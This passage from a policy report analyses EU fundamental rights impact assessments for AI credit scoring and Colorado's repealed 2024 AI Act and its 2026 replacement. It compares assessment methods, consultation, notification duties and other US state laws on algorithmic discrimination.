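| Non-discrimination | High | High | High | Medium |
| Consumer protection | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Data protection | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Effective remedy | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Non-discrimination gets a high rating because hundreds of people a year could be affected, and anyone refused credit may have to borrow elsewhere at a much higher rate. Consumer protection belongs on the list because Mantelero's annex gives credit scoring as an example of a use that can affect it.

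The bank decides to request payment records from migrants' previous countries and to have a second officer review refusals that are based mainly on a short credit history. Wrong refusals become rarer and the bank can correct them within days, so both likelihood and severity fall to medium. But the bank now holds more personal data, some of which it can't easily check, so the risk to data protection rises from low to medium.

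Averaging the four ratings would hide both the serious risk of discrimination at the start and the bank's response to it. If low counts as 1, medium as 2, high as 3 and very high as 4, the ratings add up to 7 both before and after the changes, so the average stays at 1.75. A single total, as in Canada's questionnaire, has the same weakness.

Separate ratings still depend heavily on judgement. Another assessor might rate 500 extra refusals out of 20,000 applications as a medium likelihood. A single rating for non-discrimination can also obscure differences within a group, so the bank should keep the refusal rates alongside the ratings. The bank must also decide for itself whether a medium risk of discrimination is acceptable.

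Cosentini and colleagues score the assessment numerically. Seven of the ten authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and their example is LoanLens, a credit-scoring system that combines conventional machine learning with generative AI. They assign a risk level from 1 to 10 to each answer in a questionnaire about the system, average the levels in each section, and then average the sections. They use a separate matrix to score the system's effect on each right, and combine the two results into a final score for that right.

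The framework therefore keeps the rights separate in the final results, but the questionnaire score that feeds into those results is an average. If four answers in a section score 2 and one scores 9, the average is only 3.4. The framework has special rules for certain high-risk answers, which should catch some of these cases. Numbers make it easier to compare hundreds of systems or notice that one is getting worse, but they look more exact than they are, because someone had to decide that an answer was worth 9.

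### The Catalan model

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), which supervises public bodies in Catalonia, has had a model like Mantelero's since January 2025. He led the working group that developed it with data protection officers, who oversee how organisations handle personal data. The model consists of a methodology, a template and four worked cases. APDCAT (2025) reported that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were already using it as a reference.

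Rijo (2026) reported in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the authority released free software on 7 October 2026 to guide organisations through the model. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect and gives four ratings for each right. After the user enters the planned safeguards, the program recalculates the remaining risk and exports a report. It runs on the organisation's own computer without an internet connection, so a bank could describe its scoring system without sending the details to a regulator or a software company.

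The software is most useful when a harm's likelihood and severity ratings differ. Assessors need a rule for combining the two when a harm is very unlikely but would ruin someone, and the Catalan model provides a matrix for this. Its four levels also give an undecided assessor no middle option.

But a program can't detect whether the user has left out an important right or rated a risk too low. APDCAT says that the results depend on what the organisation enters and that the organisation remains responsible for them. A Catalan report also won't replace the Commission's template once that becomes compulsory. It could still help a deployer decide what to write in the part about risks, although Article 27 doesn't require deployers to rate them.

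### What data protection assessments suggest

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU law has required since 2018 before high-risk processing of personal data, is the best evidence of what to expect from the fundamental rights impact assessment. A DPIA is supposed to cover risks to people's rights in general. Mantelero argues that in practice assessors pay little attention to rights other than data protection, and justify their conclusions in data protection terms. For example, a bank might note that it encrypts applicants' records and deletes them on time, but not examine whether it refuses too many migrants.

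FRA came to a similar conclusion about assessments of AI. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several EU countries. In a presentation of the findings, FRA (2025) reports that existing assessments did not systematically consider fundamental rights, and that organisations' efforts to reduce the risks were fragmented.

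Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, asked people who carry out DPIAs how they do it and received 29 usable responses in March 2025, mostly from data protection officers, lawyers and other specialists.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Use a text template | 90% |
| Include representatives of the people affected | 17% |
| Review the assessment after the process changes | 59% |
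| Never review it | 7% |
| Publish the results | 7% |
| Share the results with outsiders on request | 41% |
| Name complex data processing as a main difficulty | 79% |
| Name lack of time as a main difficulty | 59% |

The survey had only 29 responses, so its percentages are rough, and 17% is just five people. Hansen and colleagues found respondents largely through professional networks, which probably attracted people who take DPIAs more seriously than most, so practice elsewhere may well be worse. More than half of the respondents rated their own results good or very good, and only one rated them poor, but the survey included no independent assessment.

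The FRIA should avoid some of these problems. More than half of the respondents used a tool or template their organisation had developed, whereas every FRIA will follow the same template, so an authority can compare assessments from many banks. The authority will also receive the results without having to ask. But using the same template doesn't give anyone more time, and Article 27 is no stricter than data protection law about consulting the people affected. Reviews may be even patchier, because the deployer decides for itself whether anything has changed.

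Many organisations will have to do both a DPIA and a FRIA. Article 27 lets the FRIA build on an existing DPIA, and Catalan data protection officers have combined the two in DPD en Xarxa's 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. Combining them saves a bank, for example, from describing the same system twice. But staff may fill in the familiar data protection pages carefully and hurry through the rest.

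### Can a questionnaire assess rights?

Most Charter rights are not absolute. A bank may refuse people who can't repay, even if this affects some groups more than others, provided that its method is justified and proportionate. Showing this requires an argument specific to the bank, its applicants and the available alternatives. Cosentini and colleagues note that private companies will have to balance rights against other interests, but the Act gives no criterion for doing so.

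Human rights organisations therefore fear that deployers will treat the template as a list of boxes to tick. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against this and divides the assessment into five phases. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wants assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does, and to consider harm to whole communities, which is easy to miss on a form about individual applicants.

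In an interview published by APDCAT, Mantelero said that there were very few experts in these assessments and that data protection officers, with the right training, were the most suitable people to do them. This is realistic because many organisations already employ one, but he also says that the DPIAs the profession carries out tend to neglect rights other than data protection. A bank would be wise to add someone who knows discrimination law.

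The critics' case is strong against yes-or-no forms but weaker against questionnaires in general, and ECNL's own guide includes one. FRA found that organisations often failed to consider fundamental rights at all, and it recommended templates and questionnaires among the remedies. If the bank is asked who may be harmed, it at least has to write something about migrants. Somebody then has to compare the answer with the refusal rates to judge whether it is any good.

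### Must the people affected be heard?

Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone. According to Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI*, the Act encourages deployers of public-sector systems to involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. CECU and ENNHRI both want participation to be a real part of the assessment.

The main argument for consultation is that outsiders know things the bank does not. A debt adviser may have seen how a refusal pushes people towards expensive lenders, and a migrants' association may know which foreign records are impossible to obtain. The four ratings in Mantelero's method depend on this kind of knowledge, especially the rating of how hard a harm is to repair.

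Banks have good reasons to keep consultation modest. Next year's applicants don't yet exist as a group, and no association speaks for all of them. Consultation also takes time, which DPIA teams already lack, and a bank may not want to explain its scoring to people who could pass the details on. But two meetings with debt advisers and a migrants' association would cost very little compared with a credit-scoring system, and the bank could describe the decisions without revealing the formula.

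Consultation also does not guarantee influence. Amsterdam met welfare recipients three times about Smart Check and then went ahead against their advice. A useful minimum would be to record the objections and the deployer's answer in the assessment, so that the authority reads both.

### Notification without approval

The bank doesn't have to wait for a reply after it notifies the authority. It could report a high risk of discrimination, describe its complaints procedure and start using the system the next day. The Act doesn't oblige the authority to read every assessment or to respond by a certain date.

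Data protection law is stricter in one respect. If a DPIA shows that a high risk will remain despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give advice and can extend this by six. It can also prohibit the processing. Organisations can avoid this consultation by concluding that the remaining risk isn't high, and nobody outside may ever see that conclusion. With a FRIA, they must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, whatever those are.

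The penalty for a missing FRIA is also uncertain. The 2024 text of the Act lists the deployer duties whose breach can lead to a fine, but the list omits Article 27, so any penalty depends on national law.

Notification can still have some force. If an authority has reason to think a system endangers fundamental rights, it can investigate, using the assessment to decide where to look, and order corrections or a withdrawal. A bank also has an incentive to be careful about what it writes to its supervisor, which already inspects it, though mostly to check its solvency. If the bank reports a high risk to migrants and does nothing, a court may later see the assessment in a discrimination case, though that prospect might also tempt the bank to understate the risk.

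Police can't get authorisation to use live facial recognition in public places without a completed FRIA, the one case where the law makes the assessment a condition of use. Extending this condition to every credit-scoring system would overwhelm the authorities, and FRA has already called for them to get enough money, staff and technical support. Legislators could instead copy the rule for DPIAs and make deployers wait only when they report a high remaining risk. Authorities would also have to check a sample of the assessments that report a lower risk, or deployers would learn to avoid the wait by never reporting a high one.

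### The five questions for the rights assessment

| Question | FRIA under Article 27 |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, from 2 December 2027. Article 27 doesn't name a responsible official. |
| What must they record? | How, how often and on whom they will use the system, the risks to those people, human oversight, and what happens if something goes wrong. No fairness measure is compulsory. |
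| Who decides on the strength of the record? | The deployer, which can go ahead whatever risks it has found. Live facial recognition by police needs separate authorisation. |
| Who checks the record? | The market surveillance authority receives it but doesn't have to approve it. |
| What follows if it is missing or wrong? | A penalty if national law provides one. The authority can also act against a system that endangers people's rights. |

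## Colorado's repealed duty to assess impacts

The EU's fundamental rights assessment leaves out most private employers. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required all but the smallest employers to assess their AI hiring tools every year, and would have placed the same duty on landlords, lenders and schools. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026, about seven weeks before it was due to start. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires no impact assessment.

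### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), often called the Colorado AI Act, targeted "algorithmic discrimination". This meant unlawful differential treatment or impact that resulted from using an AI system and was based on characteristics such as age, disability, race or sex. The law covered systems that made important decisions about people or were a substantial factor in them. A factor was substantial if it helped someone make the decision and could change the outcome. This test covered more tools than New York City's, which depends on how much weight an employer gives a tool's score.

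Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law specified documents and reviews, not a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups.

Suppose a property company with 200 employees buys software that scores would-be tenants. Under the 2024 law:

1. The developer gives the company a description of the tool's uses, training data and limits, and of how it tested for discrimination. Where feasible, it supplies information through "model cards, dataset cards, or other impact assessments".
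2. The company sets up a risk management programme that specifies the principles, processes and staff it relies on to find and reduce discrimination.
3. It completes an impact assessment, and repeats it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment covers the tool's purpose, the risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them, the data, any metrics, and monitoring.
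4. It checks every year that the tool is not causing discrimination. If it finds that the tool has done so, it tells the state's attorney general within 90 days.
5. It tells applicants about the tool. Anyone it turns down gets the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if that is technically feasible.

The statute thus required the kind of information found in a model card. But it required only "any metrics", so a company that had measured nothing could leave that part of the assessment almost empty. The law also didn't require the company to finish the assessment before first using the tool, or require anyone to approve the assessment. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the public couldn't get one through the state's open records law. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions,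 such as not training the tool on their own data.

### Compliance as a defence

A firm usually takes a legal risk when it writes down a problem, which is why some New York employers keep their bias audits private. Colorado's 2024 law gave firms two reasons to write down problems despite this risk.

If the attorney general sued a firm that had complied with the law's requirements, the court would presume that the firm had used reasonable care. Read literally, this is circular, because reasonable care was itself one of the requirements. It makes sense only if "requirements" here means the documents, notices and reviews. The attorney general could still win by rebutting the presumption with evidence that the firm had been careless.

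A firm also had a defence if it discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then corrected it. Apart from that violation, it had to comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a recognised equivalent, and prove this, so it would have needed good records.

The tenant-scoring tool might mark people down for gaps in employment, which are common among people who have been seriously ill. If the property company notes this in its assessment, tells staff to disregard gaps with a medical explanation, and compares refusal rates each year, it starts a court case in a strong position. If the file instead shows that the company noticed the problem and did nothing, the attorney general has the evidence to rebut the presumption.

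The obvious danger was symbolic compliance, because Colorado's statute would have given firms the kind of shortcut that judges had already allowed employers under discrimination law. The best safeguard was the yearly check for actual discrimination, which a firm couldn't honestly complete by describing its procedures. The presumption would also have applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, so a rejected tenant who sued under ordinary discrimination law would not have faced it.

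### Postponement and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 17 May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. The law was due to start on 1 February 2026, but legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025, according to an update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

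On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Accounts of what followed differ. Cole, in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, says the attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement and the judge approved the pause the same day. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes a temporary restraining order of 27 April. If Cole is right, the pause is not evidence that the judge found xAI's arguments convincing.

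Senators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May. Both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

The documented reason for the 2024 law's repeal is a task force's work on a replacement. According to the Colorado House Democrats, the task force, convened by the governor, had spent six months on a new framework to balance the interests of businesses and consumers, and the bill enacted many of its recommendations. That work began well before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators or weakened the law's defenders, but this is an inference from the timing, and the approaching start date of 30 June would also explain the rush.

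### What changed

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about a person, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

| Dropped | Kept in some form | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers' documents on uses, training data and limits | Courts divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases |
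| Risk programme, impact assessment and yearly review | Notice to people that a tool is in use | Contracts can't shift liability for a firm's own discrimination |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Explanation, correction of data and human review after a bad outcome | 60 days to correct most violations before the attorney general sues (until 2030) |
| Presumption of reasonable care and the related defence | Enforcement by the attorney general alone | A statement that compliance is no defence under other laws |

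Developers no longer have to describe how they tested for discrimination, and they now have to disclose only "known" limitations, whereas the 2024 law also covered reasonably foreseeable ones. The new wording gives developers a reason not to compare results for disabled and non-disabled tenants, because a developer that never does so may have nothing to disclose.

The rules on human review are better. A reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. However, a firm only has to offer this review to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable".

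Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in the budget year it takes effect, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job.

### The cost of mandates

Businesses had criticised the 2024 law for its broad risk management and assessment duties, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Assessments would have cost more per applicant for firms with fewer applicants. If an assessment takes $20,000 of staff time a year, a landlord with 50,000 applicants pays 40 cents per applicant, while one with 500 pays $40. The exemption depended on the number of employees, so a landlord with 60 staff and few applicants would still have borne the full cost. Firms could have reduced the cost by covering several comparable systems with one assessment or reusing one they had written for another law.

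Without actual cost figures, it is hard to judge whether the duties were too expensive. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no quantitative cost estimate even for the new law. The public could request a cost-benefit analysis of the draft rules only within five days of their publication, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

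The argument has continued since notices replaced assessments. Crenshaw objects that the October 2026 draft requires a deployer to name each source of personal data, including its suppliers' sources. Crenshaw also wants at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final. The department has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replies that this promise doesn't bind the department.

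### What consumer and civil rights groups wanted

At the Senate hearing on 5 May, the sides were unusually mixed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the ACLU of Colorado, a disability rights coalition and the Colorado Technology Association among the supporters. Consumer Reports, a communications workers' union and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce all wanted amendments. The summary doesn't give their reasons, and they presumably wanted different amendments.

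In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of both laws, defended the new one by arguing that someone who loses a home, a job or health care because of automated technology deserves to know the criteria and to have mistakes corrected. This is a real benefit to someone a company has just turned down, who gains little from an impact assessment in the company's files.

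But individual explanations can't reveal a pattern. Suppose the property company refuses 160 of 400 disabled applicants (40%) and 800 of 4,000 others (20%). Each of the 960 people refused could receive an accurate letter about their own application, and none would learn that the company refuses disabled people twice as often. The pattern appears only when someone adds up the results, which the new law doesn't require. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations have since urged the attorney general to write stronger rules.

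### The governor's and federal officials' objections

Fox News reported that Governor Polis was concerned the 2024 law might alienate technology companies in Colorado. Moving its offices would not have exempted a company, though, because the law applied to anyone doing business in the state. The law also referred firms to frameworks they could use everywhere. The governor's concern makes more sense for a small developer that might have stopped selling to Colorado customers.

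The US Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional right to equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, and because it exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. One partial reply is that the law covered only "unlawful" differences, so it relied largely on existing discrimination law. But the department also objects to liability for unintentional effects in other contexts. The diversity exemption was narrower than the department's description suggests. It applied to systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, for example by advertising flats more widely.

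xAI also made a free speech argument. As Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) reports, it claimed that the law would embed "the State's preferred views" in AI systems. This is more plausible for a chatbot that answers political questions than for software that scores tenants. The law also expressly imposed no obligation that would infringe freedom of speech, although a clause like that leaves a court to decide where the line is.

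### Texas, Illinois and California

Other large states regulate discrimination by AI without copying Colorado's 2024 model. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has applied since January 2026. The pro-business Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an amendment to Illinois's human rights law that took effect the same month. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) compares Colorado's new law with California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day. California has separate rules on discrimination in employment.

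| State | What the law prohibits | Must a firm assess the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Developing or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone don't prove intent. | No |
| Illinois | Employers' use of AI with a discriminatory effect, or of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups | No |
| California | Employment discrimination, including through automated tools | A privacy risk assessment, for larger businesses whose tools replace human decisions |

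An employer whose tool selects too few women faces little legal risk under Texas's AI law unless it meant to discriminate, but in Illinois the effect alone can be a violation. California's privacy rules generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. A business does not have to offer this for some hiring tools, but only if they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate, which is difficult to show without test results.

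### What is still worth documenting

A Colorado firm can still be liable under discrimination law, so it still has reasons to test its tools and keep the results. One reason is that a court may divide fault between a tool's developer and the company that uses it. Suppose a court awards a rejected tenant $100,000. If the developer knew that the tool gave lower scores to disabled people and didn't tell the property company, the court might assign the developer 70% of the fault, or $70,000. If the developer had warned the property company in writing, that company might owe most of the money. Both firms therefore have good reason to keep dated copies of what they told each other.

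The draft rules would also restore some of the value that records had as a defence. As Crenshaw describes them, they presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome matched. A firm can rebut this with evidence from the time of the decision, such as notes showing that an employee independently reviewed the tenant's references and income. Crenshaw objects that the presumption penalises a careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool. The objection is fair if the reviewer took no notes, but without such a presumption a firm could claim that almost any tool was only advisory.

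California's employment rules also treat anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The Washington Legal Foundation reports that Connecticut's new law allows courts to consider such testing too. It advises employers to test for unequal effects even where no law requires an audit.

A firm that tests its system risks creating evidence that can be used against it in court, especially if it finds a problem and carries on as before. Firms can respond by fixing what they find, by testing under a lawyer's supervision to keep the results confidential, or by not testing. The 2024 law discouraged firms from not testing, because a firm that skipped the assessment broke the law and lost the presumption of reasonable care. Now a firm has to weigh a possible future lawsuit against the certain cost of testing, and a firm that expects few lawsuits may well decide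 not to test.

### The five questions for both Colorado laws

| Question | 2024 law (never applied) | Senate Bill 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Small deployers could skip some duties. | Developers and deployers of tools that materially influence decisions, whatever their size. |
| What must they record? | The developer's tests for discrimination, the deployer's risk programme and a yearly impact assessment. No set fairness measure. | Uses, types of training data, known limits, notices and proof of compliance. No test for discrimination. |
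| Who decides on the strength of the record? | The deployer, which had to use reasonable care but needed nobody's approval. | A human reviewer can overturn a single decision. Nobody has to decide whether the tool should stay in use. |
| Who checks the record? | The attorney general, on request. | The attorney general, and courts in discrimination cases. |
| What follows if it is missing or wrong? | Loss of the presumption, and a possible penalty for an unfair trade practice. | Usually 60 days to correct the violation, then a possible penalty. Discrimination claims are separate. |
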